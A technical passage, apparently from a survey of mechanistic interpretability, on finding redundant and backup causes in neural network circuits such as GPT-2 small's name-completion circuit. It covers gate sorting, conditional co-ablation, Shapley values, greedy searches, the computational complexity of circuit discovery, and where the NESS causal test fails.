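They tried the rule on GPT-2 small's name-completion task. For each kind of gate, they removed one or two edges into the same receiver and measured how much the receiver still affected the output, using KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are).

| Edges kept | AND | OR | ADDER |
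|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| one | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.32 or 0.36 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Part of this pattern follows from the method itself, since the rule picks OR edges because removing one alone does little, and a receiver with no clean input left can hardly affect the output. Even so, the OR column is closer to the merging-fires case than the partial duplication in GPT-2 small's early MLP layers is, because either edge alone preserves nearly all of the receiver's effect. However, this redundancy is at one receiver inside the network, and the final answer may not depend on that receiver.

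The gates also explain why faithful circuits leave out causes. The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage contains every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate. Apart from the ADDER edges, the first circuit is a minimal sufficient set and the second is a minimal blocking set.

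Chen and colleagues used the removal test of completeness, so lower accuracy means a more complete circuit. The table shows accuracy on name completion after they removed circuits of 100 edges. Edge Pruning uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep.

| Discovery method | Noising | Denoising | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Attribution patching | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
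| Edge Pruning | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Attribution patching gained the most from combining noising and denoising. It scores each edge with all the others in place, so under noising it finds no OR edges. ACDC and Edge Pruning usually find one edge per OR gate, and which one depends on the search order or the starting values. Combining the two directions made this choice less arbitrary. Across 30 random seeds, it reduced the average difference between two 1,000-edge Edge Pruning circuits by about 90 edges. Denoising alone was nearly as good as the combination for completeness, but its circuits were much less faithful. The combined circuits were about as faithful as those from noising.

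The sorting rule is sensitive to the relative sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, it includes ADDER edges that the denoising circuit is too small to include, and the rule labels them AND. The team compared a 100-edge noising circuit with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges and found the least mislabelling when the sizes were nearly equal, so it used equal sizes. But because the two circuits share the ADDER edges, making them the same size forces the numbers of AND and OR edges to be equal. The team reports nearly equal numbers for ACDC, which may be a result of matching the sizes rather than a property of GPT-2 small.

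The rule can't classify the inputs of TWO-OF-THREE, because noising and denoising both give 0 for every input. A greedy method such as ACDC does slightly better because it leaves removed edges removed. Under noising, it drops A1, and A2 and A3 then become necessary. Under denoising, restoring A1 changes nothing, so the method drops A1 but leaves it restored, and restoring either A2 or A3 then turns Y on. Both runs return A2 and A3 but miss A1, and the rule labels the pair an ADDER gate. The completeness measure doesn't detect the omission, since removing A2 and A3 turns Y off. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule doesn't capture gates such as XOR. They argue correctly that three types are enough to cover every edge the two searches find, but the searches may not find every cause.

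In BACKUP, denoising also finds the edge from S to K. The rule labels this an OR edge, even though K stayed off in the clean run.

Averaging over prompts can create a false gate. Suppose A1 alone produces the answer on half the prompts and A2 alone produces it on the rest. Noising and denoising then both give each input half the full effect, which looks like an ADDER gate, although no answer had two causes. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed that such a mixture can easily go unnoticed. They searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using a dataset that was half arithmetic and half questions about which object was in which box. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box questions. But a circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, and one found on the box questions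 alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic. Only 28% of the mixed circuit's edges belonged to both separate circuits. Rai and colleagues therefore group prompts with similar attribution scores before averaging.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues, who measured how GPT-2 small's backup heads take over from its name movers, also developed a method for finding such backups. In conditional co-ablation, the researcher supplies a primary set, such as the three name movers, and each remaining head u gets a score:

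growth(u) = size of u's ablation effect with the primary set removed − size of u's ablation effect with the primary set intact

The size reflects how far the ablation shifts the model's predictions across its whole vocabulary, not just between the two names.

This amounts to a NESS test with a single group T, which the researcher chooses. In OR, supplying A1 raises the effect of ablating A2 from 0 to 1. In TWO-OF-THREE, supplying A1 reveals both A2 and A3, but supplying A1 and A2 reveals nothing because Y is already off. In BACKUP, supplying P gives S and K a score of 1 each. Like the recomputed reading of the NESS test, the method therefore finds components that could sustain the output rather than those that produced it.

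The team proved that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, so no score based only on those measurements can tell them apart. They also proved that the change in a head's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the primary set. With three name movers, there are seven such interactions. The method measures their sum without measuring each one, but positive and negative interactions can cancel.

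Gong and colleagues tested whether the score ranked the eight documented backup heads above the other 133 heads. They report ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. Growth scored 0.941. The best attribution score from the intact model, an adapted version of GradDrop, reached 0.665. The ablation effect after removing the name movers, without the subtraction, reached 0.758. Comparing the two states seems to matter more than how the effects are measured, because subtracting GradDrop scores in the same way gave 0.938.

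To test whether any damage of similar size would expose the backups, the team searched 5,000 random groups of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and total change to the output. Supplying these wrong sets gave an average of only 0.40. Supplying just one of the three name movers still gave 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct set lowered the result to 0.74. Leaving out part of the primary set is therefore safer than adding to it.

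Despite the high ROC-AUC, only four of the eight backups were among the method's eight highest-ranked heads. The method also benefits from the labels, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers. To address this, the team defined a second group of five dormant heads from the intact model alone, and growth scored 0.983 on that group. However, a much simpler measure scored 0.93 on the documented backups without any ablation. It tracked how closely a head's output size varied with those of the name movers across prompts. This result doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only measurements of one component at a time.

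The team then added the eight highest-ranked heads to a circuit without backups. They measured incompleteness as the difference between how the circuit and the full model responded to losing the name movers. Adding the heads reduced incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, below the documented circuit's 0.30. The top eight heads under the simpler score, which omits the subtraction, reduced it further, to 0.18, although only one of them was a documented backup.

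Gong and colleagues argue that a circuit can match the model's response without containing the right heads. As a further check, they removed each selection together with the name movers and compared the resulting logit difference with the one from removing the name movers and the documented backups. The two differed by an average of 0.99 for growth and 1.71 for the simpler score. Randomly chosen heads gave 1.24, so growth was only slightly better than chance.

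The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker still. The rank correlation between growth and measured repair averaged 0.123, ranging from 0.03 for heads that detect duplicate tokens to 0.20 for name movers. In eight other models, the team removed the main induction heads, which help continue repeated sequences, along with ten more heads chosen by growth. In every model, this did more damage than removing ten random heads. On average, though, removing heads chosen by applying GradDrop to the intact model did slightly more damage than removing those chosen by growth.

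Having to supply a primary set is a larger obstacle. Path patching could provide one in BACKUP, where it finds P, but not in OR, where it gives 0 for both inputs. A researcher could instead supply each component in turn as the primary set. In a monotone circuit, this would find every cause with a degree of responsibility of at least 1/2, including both inputs of OR and all three inputs of TWO-OF-THREE. It would still miss all the inputs of a three-way OR, where two inputs have to be off before the third matters.

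### Shapley values

Shapley values avoid having to choose a group by averaging over all of them. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's reward among its members, and Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied them to the parts of a neural network. Let V(G) be the network's performance when only the components in group G are active. The researcher imagines adding components one at a time, and a component's value is the average improvement when it is added, over every possible order:

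value of c = average of [V(components added before c, plus c) − V(components added before c)]

In OR, the first input to arrive turns Y on, so each input gets 1/2. In TWO-OF-THREE, the second input to arrive turns Y on. Each input comes second in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3. The Shapley value therefore distinguishes the two circuits, unlike the degree of responsibility.

In BACKUP, if the network recomputes K, P gets 2/3 and S and K get 1/6 each. P turns Y on unless S and K both come before it, which happens in a third of the orders. If K stays frozen at its clean value of 0, P gets 1 and S and K get 0.

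Under a monotone yes-or-no criterion, a component c has a positive Shapley value exactly when it is a NESS cause. Suppose the components are added in some order, and let T be the set of components that come after c. Adding c turns the effect on if the effect persists when T is ablated but not when both T and c are ablated, which is the ablation form of the NESS test. Computing exact Shapley values is therefore a complete NESS test, but it requires testing every subset.

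Without monotonicity, a cause can have a value of 0. Ghorbani and Zou describe two neurons that help when both are present or both are absent but do harm when only one is present. Their formula covers all these cases, as they point out, but it can give both neurons a value of 0. If performance is 0 with both or neither and −1 with only one, each neuron lowers performance by 1 when it is added first and raises it by 1 when it is added second, so its average contribution is 0.

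Redundant causes also tend to get low scores, because the scores have to add up to the network's total performance. In an OR with 100 inputs, each input gets 0.01, and a researcher who keeps only high-scoring components would discard all of them.

Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by sampling. They remove components in random orders and average the drop in performance each one causes, stopping each order once performance is close to zero. They also keep a confidence interval for each component and continue sampling only those whose place in the top k is still uncertain, which is a multi-armed bandit method. In an image network with 2,976 filters, it reduced the samples needed for most filters from about 100,000 to fewer than 10,000. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same scheme.

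The method is good at finding a few critical parts. Removing the ten highest-scoring of 17,216 filters from the image network Inception-v3 cut its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%. But a search for the top k components soon stops sampling low-scoring ones, and members of a large redundant group are likely to score low.

Measuring redundancy between pairs of components can recover some of what a single score misses. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports an experiment on ten heads (1,024 possible subsets) from GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit. It separates each pair's interaction into redundancy, where one head can replace the other, and synergy, where the heads need each other. Among heads with different roles, the strongest redundancy was between head 5 in layer 5 and head 0 in layer 3, which both help detect the repeated name. In the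 comparison of noising and denoising, head 5 in layer 5 had behaved like an input to an AND. A component can therefore be redundant with one component and still depend on others.

### Correcting gradients for interactions

Edin and colleagues, who showed that gradients nearly vanish in the OR pattern inside attention, also developed a correction called Gradient Interaction Modifications. It changes the backward pass to approximate the effect of lowering several attention scores together.

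It does this by recomputing the softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads attention more evenly. Suppose two positions with the same useful content each have a weight of 0.495, and a third with no useful content has 0.01. The slope of the output with respect to the first position's score depends on the product of the first and third weights, which is about 0.005. At a temperature of 2, the weights become about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the product rises to about 0.031. Lowering one useful position's score then shifts more of its attention to the third position, so the other useful position masks less of the effect.

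The method has two other corrections. One holds the layer norm scale fixed, which removes the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda traced to rescaling. The other halves the gradient-based estimate when two multiplied terms depend on the same input. For example, if X = 3, Q = 4X and K = 5X, then setting X to 0 lowers QK by 180, but the uncorrected estimate is 360 because it includes the effect of X once through Q and again through K.

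Edin and colleagues found attention self-repair in every input they examined, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. On a benchmark of circuit performance, their method averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method with results on every task. The methods differed little on a second measure, which ignores whether a component helps or hurts. The team suggests the gain may come from distinguishing helpful components from harmful ones.

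The correction for redundancy, the temperature change, may also have contributed less than the other two. The team tested each correction on the related task of finding which input words matter. With one Llama model on a question-answering dataset, the score stayed at 0.72 without the temperature change, but fell to 0.49 without the fixed layer norm and 0.47 without the halving.

Even where it works, the temperature change addresses only redundancy among positions in one attention head. It does not address two heads in different layers that do the same job, or a neuron whose output is capped like Y in OR. The team also doubts that estimating the joint effect is always appropriate, because the correction assumes that a change to an early component alters all the interacting attention scores, while a real change may alter only some of them.

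### Greedy set search

A greedy search looks directly for a sufficient set of components. The search in *LAWFUL* (2026) starts with no components and repeatedly adds the one that brings the circuit closest to the full model's behaviour. Once the circuit is good enough, the search tries deleting components in eight random orders and keeps the smallest result. The researchers wait until the search has finished to check whether the circuit is necessary.

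In OR, this search adds one input and stops. In TWO-OF-THREE, no single input helps, so the search picks the first one by a fixed order and then adds another. The deletion stage can't recover the missing input, because it can only remove components.

Starting the deletions from the whole network would help if the researcher tries several orders and keeps every result, not just the smallest. In a monotone circuit, each order of deletion ends with a minimal sufficient set, so every component left in any result is a cause. With eight random orders, the researcher would find both inputs of a two-input OR 127 times in 128, but at most eight inputs of a 144-input OR.

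In circuits that are not monotone, deleting one component can make another deletable after the search has already kept it. Hadad and colleagues therefore repeat the pass until they can't delete any more components. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested bisection, a faster but riskier search that repeatedly halves the range of possible set sizes. Bisection assumes that larger ablations do at least as much damage as smaller ones, but they sometimes do less because of self-repair. It found the true minimum for 84–100% of predictions, depending on the model, but in one case its set was 25 components larger than the minimum.

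Another approach is to remove the first circuit and search again. Punzo and colleagues did this and found no strong backup for choosing between living and non-living nouns. In OR, the method finds A2 after removing A1. In TWO-OF-THREE, the first circuit contains two inputs, and the third can't turn Y on without them, so the second search finds nothing even though the third input is a cause. Punzo and colleagues note that a backup might be spread over many more edges, or appear only with different prompts or a different search objective.

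The table compares these methods on the clean runs, assuming ties go to the lower-numbered component. For conditional co-ablation, the primary set is A1 in the first two circuits and P in BACKUP.

| Method | OR | TWO-OF-THREE | BACKUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate sorting, one edge at a time | A1, A2 | none | P, S |
| Conditional co-ablation | A2 | A2, A3 | S, K |
| Shapley values, K recomputed | 1/2 each | 1/3 each | P: 2/3, S and K: 1/6 each |
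| Greedy addition | A1 | A1, A2 | P |
| Greedy addition, then a second search | A1, A2 | A1, A2 | P, S, K |

### Sampling what to hold fixed

Greedy addition stops at the first sufficient set it finds, so it is the only method in the table that picks out P alone in BACKUP. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* offers a more principled way to identify the active cause. Its main example is a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects every woman. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. The bank would still have rejected her if she had been a man with bad credit or a woman with good credit, so neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test.

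The case has the same structure as BACKUP. P stands for being a woman, S for having bad credit, and K for failing a credit check, though the check never took place. SHAP, a popular attribution tool based on Shapley values, divides the blame roughly equally between gender and credit. Holding K at its actual value shows that only Alice's gender mattered.

The modified Halpern–Pearl definition gives the same answer, but the researcher has to search for a suitable set of variables to hold fixed. The framework replaces this search with an average. It draws candidate causes, alternative values and sets of variables to hold fixed from distributions the researcher chooses. For each draw, it checks whether the outcome would persist if the candidate kept its actual value and change if the candidate took the alternative one. Under certain conditions, the resulting score is provably positive exactly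 when the candidate is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. The scores agreed with the exact verdicts in all ten checks on a small model that included overdetermination and preemption.

Sampling works less well when a cause appears only under a rare combination. If ten particular variables must be held, and each draw holds each variable with probability 1/2, only about 1 draw in 1,000 will reveal the cause. The researchers acknowledge that, in the worst case, sampling can take as much computation as checking every set. The scores also depend on the chosen distributions. In BACKUP, ablating P turns Y off only in draws that hold K, so a researcher who holds K twice as often will find that P matters twice as often.

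## What the tests cost to run

To show that a component is a NESS cause, a researcher has to find a group T of other components whose ablation leaves the output dependent on that component. Trying one group takes one forward pass, so the number of groups the researcher has to try mostly determines how much compute the test takes.

### Counting forward passes

The table shows how many passes it takes to ablate every group of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads on one prompt. The times assume an illustrative rate of 1,000 passes a second.

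| Heads ablated together | Passes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | under a second |
| 2 | 10,296 | 10 seconds |
| 3 | 487,344 | 8 minutes |
| 4 | 17,178,876 | 5 hours |
| any number | about 2.2 × 10^43 | about 7 × 10^32 years |

The first row is ordinary noising. Under a monotone criterion, adding the pairs finds every cause with a degree of responsibility of at least 1/2, and adding the triples extends this to 1/3. This is practical for heads on a single prompt, but much less so for neurons. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, which form about 680 million pairs, and testing them all would take eight days at the same rate.

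Some methods need far fewer passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of components. GradDrop needs one backward pass for each layer it blocks, so 12 for GPT-2 small. For conditional co-ablation, the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of candidates. With the three name movers as the primary set, 141 heads remain, and each needs one run with the name movers intact and one with them ablated. Adding a baseline run for each condition gives 284 runs. That total covers only one primary set, and using each head in turn as the primary set would mean testing all 10,296 pairs.

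Path patching takes more computation because it tests edges. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other, and 144 direct routes from a head to the output, for a total of 9,648 edges. Wang and colleagues' procedure can share its first two runs among all the edges but needs two more for each edge, or about 19,000 runs in total. Each head also has three separate inputs from the residual stream, and patching these separately roughly triples the count. These counts are for testing edges one at a time. Testing every possible set of edges is infeasible because the number of sets has about 2,900 digits.

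### Finding a cause and checking a particular one

Finding some cause is far easier than these numbers suggest. A researcher can put the 144 heads in any order and ablate the first 72. If the effect survives, they ablate the first 108 next, and if it doesn't, the first 36. They keep halving the range until they find a point where the effect survives but ablating the next head as well destroys it. This takes at most eight passes.

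*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) uses this kind of search to find quasi-minimal circuits, which work but contain at least one known breaking point. The breaking point also passes the ablation form of the NESS test when T is the set of heads before it in the order. If the criterion is monotone, the search therefore identifies one cause in eight passes, even in a circuit where noising finds none.

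Hadad and colleagues compare this search with three slower ones. The table uses their query counts to show how many passes each search would need on GPT-2 small's heads, at one pass per check.

| Search | Checks for n components | For 144 heads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | about log₂ n | 8 | quasi-minimal circuit |
| One greedy pass | n | 144 | minimal sufficient set, if the criterion is monotone |
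| Repeated greedy passes | up to n(n + 1)/2 | 10,440 | locally minimal circuit |
| Blocking sets of up to three components | up to about n³/6 | 497,784 | lower bound on circuit size, and sometimes the smallest circuit |

One greedy pass is enough under a monotone criterion because the circuit only shrinks. If removing a head breaks the circuit early in the pass, removing that head later would also break the circuit, so the researcher never has to retest it.

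Deciding whether a particular head is a cause is a different problem, which corresponds to feature relevancy in Huang and colleagues' work on input features. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal sufficient explanation. A greedy pass finds only one minimal set, and a head missing from it may still belong to another.

A constructed example shows how hard this can be. Take a puzzle with 50 true-or-false questions and a list of rules, such as "question 1 is true or question 3 is false". Build a circuit with two components for each question, one for each answer, and one further component, C. All 101 components are on in the clean run, and Y is on if either of these holds:

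- Both answers to some question are on.
- C is on, and every rule has at least one of its permitted answers on.

This circuit is monotone, and finding a minimal sufficient set is trivial because the two answers to question 1 form such a set. Showing that C is a cause, however, requires a T that turns off at least one answer to every question, or Y would stay on without C. The remaining answers must still satisfy every rule, or Y would be off even before C is ablated. Those answers then solve the puzzle, so C is a cause exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and finding a suitable T means solving it.

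Computer scientists call this kind of puzzle satisfiability, and it is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as everything else in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for solving any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists. NESS membership in a monotone circuit is in NP because two runs are enough to check a proposed T, and the puzzle shows that it is NP-complete.

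The problem can become harder still if a set has to be sufficient under every setting of the other components, as Beckers requires. Two runs are no longer enough to confirm a proposed T, because the researcher has to check every setting. The question has the form "is there a set such that, for every setting, the effect occurs?" Problems of this form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. Feature relevancy usually also has this form, since an explanation has to guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take.

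Random orders are a practical compromise. Under a monotone criterion, the binary search stops at each component with a probability equal to its Shapley value. Finding every input of a 144-input OR would take about 800 random orders on average, or 6,400 passes. But if the 50-question puzzle had only one solution, which needed all 50 answers, the search would almost never stop at C.

The frozen reading sometimes avoids the problem. Its first round only adds up saved contributions, so it needs no new passes. If the researcher also fixes the final layer norm's scale, the logit difference is a constant plus one number for each head. A head is then a cause if adding it to some group of other heads lifts the total over the threshold. Checking this is still NP-complete in principle, but it becomes easy if the researcher rounds the contributions to, say, 0.01. There are then only a few thousand possible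 totals, and a program can find the reachable ones by adding one head at a time. This gives exact NESS verdicts for the rounded numbers if every head pushes the logit difference in the same direction. Negative name movers make the criterion non-monotone, so a head can pass this test without belonging to a minimal sufficient set.

### Hardness results for circuits

Adolfi and colleagues worked out the complexity of many such questions for multi-layer perceptrons, mostly treating each neuron as a component and ablating it by removal. They distinguish circuits that have to work on one given input from those that have to work on every input. Their results involve three more complexity classes. A problem is in coNP if a "no" answer has a proof that can be checked quickly. Π₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "for every X, is there a Y?" #P contains problems of counting solutions. A problem is "hard"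 for a class if it is at least as hard as every problem in the class, whether or not it belongs to the class itself.

| Question | One input | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most k neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is there a minimal sufficient circuit of at most k neurons? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Can ablating at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
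| Do at most k neurons intersect every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Does the output survive the loss of any k neurons from a given list? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π₂ᵖ |
| How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Which circuit is quasi-minimal? | polynomial time | open |

The fourth row describes what they call a necessary circuit, which matches Hadad and colleagues' strict definition of a blocking set. It is useful because ablating it disables every sufficient circuit, however redundant the network is.

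The proof for the first row turns a search for mutual acquaintances into a search for a small sufficient circuit. Suppose we want to know whether a group contains four people who all know each other. The network has one neuron for each person and one for each pair of acquaintances. A pair neuron turns on only if both people's neurons are on. The output turns on if at least six pair neurons are on, because four people form six pairs. A sufficient circuit of 12 neurons, counting one input and one output, exists exactly when four such people do. Searching for such groups is an NP-complete problem, so searching for small sufficient circuits is at least as hard.

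This network has only four layers, including the input and output, so shallow networks are not necessarily easier to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues also considered whether the search time might grow rapidly only with some quantity that stays small in practice, such as the depth, the largest weight or the size of the requested circuit. For sufficient circuits, they proved that the problem remains intractable even when all of these are small, under a standard assumption similar to P ≠ NP.

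Approximating the smallest sufficient, blocking or necessary circuit is also hard in the worst case. No polynomial-time method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or get as close to the smallest as the user likes in exchange for more time. The team also ruled out three kinds of probabilistic method: those that are wrong on only a few inputs, those that are right with high probability, and those that are always right and usually fast. All these results rest on unproven but widely accepted assumptions.

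The difficulty of finding a minimal sufficient circuit of any size for one input remained an open question. A greedy pass is guaranteed to find such a circuit only if the criterion is monotone.

The result about surviving losses is more encouraging, because the time needed to check a list of suspected components grows exponentially with the length of the list but only polynomially with the size of the network. A list of 20 components has about a million groups to ablate, which would take 17 minutes of passes at the earlier rate. The 26 heads of the name-completion circuit have 67 million groups, which would take 19 hours. A researcher could therefore run a complete NESS test within a short list, but it would miss any cause that matters only when a component outside the list is off.

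These are worst-case results, and trained networks may be easier than the ones in the proofs. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy could make a sufficient circuit easier to find, because there are more of them. They doubt that this makes the search easy in trained networks in general, since existing discovery methods often disagree or return unfaithful circuits. That evidence is indirect, because poor methods could fail in the same way on easy networks. Redundancy also helps only if a researcher wants one circuit, because finding every cause means searching through more sets.

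Adolfi and colleagues also use their results to explain how the automated method ACDC performs. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These can reproduce the behaviour while containing many unnecessary neurons. For the NP-complete questions, they suggest translating the network into a satisfiability problem and using existing solvers, which often work well in practice despite the worst-case limits.

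### The Halpern–Pearl definitions

Checking a cause under the Halpern–Pearl definitions is also computationally hard, though the 2015 version is easier than the earlier ones. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) reports Eiter and Lukasiewicz's 2002 complexity result for the original definition and proves a new one for the 2005 update. Halpern later proved one for the modified definition he introduced in 2015.

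| Definition | Is this one variable a cause? | Is this set of variables a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | NP-complete if variables have two values, otherwise Σ₂ᵖ-complete | causes are always single variables |
| Updated (2005) | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | D₂ᵖ-complete |
| Modified (2015) | NP-complete | D₁ᵖ-complete |

A problem is in D₁ᵖ if its answer is "yes" exactly when one NP question and one coNP question both have the answer "yes". D₂ᵖ is defined the same way, with one question from Σ₂ᵖ and one from Π₂ᵖ.

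Under the modified definition, whether the effect depends on X is an NP question, because a proposed set of variables to hold fixed and an alternative value of X can be checked by running the model once. Showing that no smaller part of X would suffice is a coNP question, but this check is unnecessary when X is a single variable. The updated definition is harder to test because the effect must also survive every subset of the other changes.

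Halpern's NP result is for single variables. It does not directly cover redundant components, such as the inputs of an OR, because each is only part of a cause. A researcher who starts with A1 therefore also has to find A2. In a monotone model, Du and Chen's equivalence with the NESS test removes this extra difficulty.

### The price of certified sufficiency

Each check so far has required one forward pass, which is enough to test a circuit on one input with fixed ablation values. Hadad and colleagues measured how the amount of computation changes when a verifier has to prove that a circuit works across a continuous range of inputs.

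The same greedy search was run in two versions. The first checked each removal on three sample images. The second required a verifier to prove that, with the components outside the circuit set to zero, the circuit's output would stay close to the model's for every image within a small distance of those samples. The circuits from the first version were then tested against the second version's stricter standard.

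| Dataset | Components in network | Time, sampled | Time, certified | Sampled circuits that were robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 72 filters | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 46.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 0.11 s | 991 s | 27.6% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 31 neurons | 0.31 s | 612 s | 19.2% |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 0.01 s | 180 s | 9.5% |

All the certified circuits were robust, as the method guarantees. They were only slightly larger than the sampled ones, averaging 19.2 filters instead of 16.5 on CIFAR-10, but finding them took about 13,000 times as long on that dataset. Both searches make one check per component, so nearly all the extra time comes from the certified checks, which took about 40 seconds each on CIFAR-10. Exact verification of networks like these is NP-hard.

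Certifying robustness to different patched values took even longer on CIFAR-10, at 5,409 seconds. The verifier also timed out on 31% of the CIFAR-10 circuits found with zero or mean ablation, and the team excluded these when calculating how many were robust.

A stronger guarantee can also make the circuit less informative. When the team allowed each pixel in the MNIST images to vary five times as much, the search took 1,700 seconds, and the average circuit grew from 15.8 neurons to 28.8 of the network's 31. None of the sampled circuits was robust over that range.

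Searching for the smallest possible circuit takes the most computation. The search ablates each component alone, then every pair and every triple, skipping any group that contains a blocking set it has already found. It then calculates the smallest set that shares a component with every blocking set found. The size of this set is a lower bound on the size of any sufficient circuit, so if the set is itself a sufficient circuit, no smaller one exists.

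For a NESS test, the list of blocking sets is more useful than the circuit. The search skips groups that contain a known blocking set, so every set it records is minimal if the criterion is monotone. Every component in those sets is therefore a cause.

Hadad and colleagues tried this search only on the MNIST network. With 31 neurons, there are up to 4,991 groups to check for each image. They limited each check to 30 seconds and ran the checks across 14 processors, so one image could take up to about three hours. GPT-2 small's heads would require 100 times as many checks, and each would be much harder because transformers are still difficult to verify.

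## Where a NESS test for circuits fails

The NESS test would give misleading results on some circuits even with unlimited computing power. It works best when every component either helps produce the output or has no effect on it. Its results also depend on what the researcher counts as a component, an ablation and an effect, and a different choice can change whether a component qualifies as a cause.

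### When adding components breaks a sufficient set

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all of GPT-2 small's attention heads hurts name completion less than ablating only the circuit's 26. This held for 860 of 1,000 pairs of prompts, so it isn't a product of averaging. If a researcher set the threshold for the effect between the two results, keeping no heads would be sufficient for the effect, but keeping the 118 heads outside the circuit would not.

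The rule that ablating everything must remove the effect excludes that threshold, but it doesn't make the criterion monotone. The contributions of the 118 heads change sign when the circuit is ablated, so whether these heads help a set depends on what else the set contains. Under the frozen reading, each kept head retains its contribution from the clean run and the final layer norm keeps its scale, so ablating the circuit can't change those signs. Adding a head can then make a sufficient set insufficient only if that head already contributed against the right name in the clean run.

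Freezing doesn't help with the XOR network of Hadad and colleagues, where no component reacts to any other. In that network, v1 alone gives the right output, while v2 cancels v3 and v4 cancels v5. The five minimal sufficient sets are v1 alone and the four pairs that combine v2 or v3 with v4 or v5. The NESS test therefore counts v1 to v5 as causes, although v2 to v5 cancel out in the full network.

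In the case of the merging fires, each fire would have burned the house whether or not the other was there. But here, the pair of v2 and v4 gives the right answer only if v1 is missing, and v1 was present.

The components can be grouped in more than one way. In one grouping, v1 produces the answer and the other components cancel out. In another, v1, v2 and v4 cancel out, because v4 is the XOR of v1 and v2, and v3 and v5 produce the answer. Nothing in the network favours one grouping over another, so listing all five components as causes is defensible. But it would be a mistake to treat v2 and v4 as a second mechanism running alongside v1.

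We can avoid this mistake by requiring a set to be sufficient whatever values the other components take. The only minimal sufficient set is then v1 to v5 together. For networks too large to verify this, a faster check is to add randomly chosen components back to a minimal set and record how often the effect remains. If it usually disappears, the set probably didn't produce the output in the full model.

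### Components that push against the output

When Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised GPT-2 small's two negative name movers one at a time, the logit difference rose by 1.25 for head 7 in layer 10 and by 0.83 for head 10 in layer 11. Under the frozen reading, a head with a negative contribution never belongs to a minimal sufficient set for the right name, because the set would still be sufficient without it. The NESS test therefore cannot distinguish such a head from one connected to nothing.

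This is reasonable if the question is what caused the answer, since a firefighter who sprays a burning house did not help to burn it down. But someone who wants to know why the model wasn't more confident needs to know which components worked against the answer. A mirror image of the ablation test would find these inhibitors. In the ablation test, the researcher looks for a group T whose ablation makes the effect depend on component c. In the mirror image, the researcher looks for a T whose ablation destroys the effect when c is in place but not when c is ablated too. For example, if ablating one name mover takes the logit difference just below the threshold, and ablating a negative name mover as well brings it back above, then the negative name mover is an inhibitor.

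Heads that can switch roles complicate the recomputed reading. After Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised the three main name movers, noising head 7 in layer 10 lowered the logit difference by 0.27 instead of raising it. Head 2 in layer 11, one of the backup heads, switched in the same way: noising it had raised the logit difference by 0.36, but now lowered it by 0.24. At a suitable threshold, the recomputed test would count both heads as causes of an answer they worked against in the clean run.

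A more serious error occurs when one component holds back an inhibitor, as S does in this circuit:

Q = R and not S

Y = P and not Q

P, R and S are on in the clean run, so Q is off and Y is on. If a researcher ablates S, R turns Q on, and Q turns Y off, so S is a but-for cause of the output. But under either reading, the only minimal sufficient set is P alone, because ablating everything else sets Q to 0, as S did in the clean run. The NESS test therefore doesn't count S as a cause.

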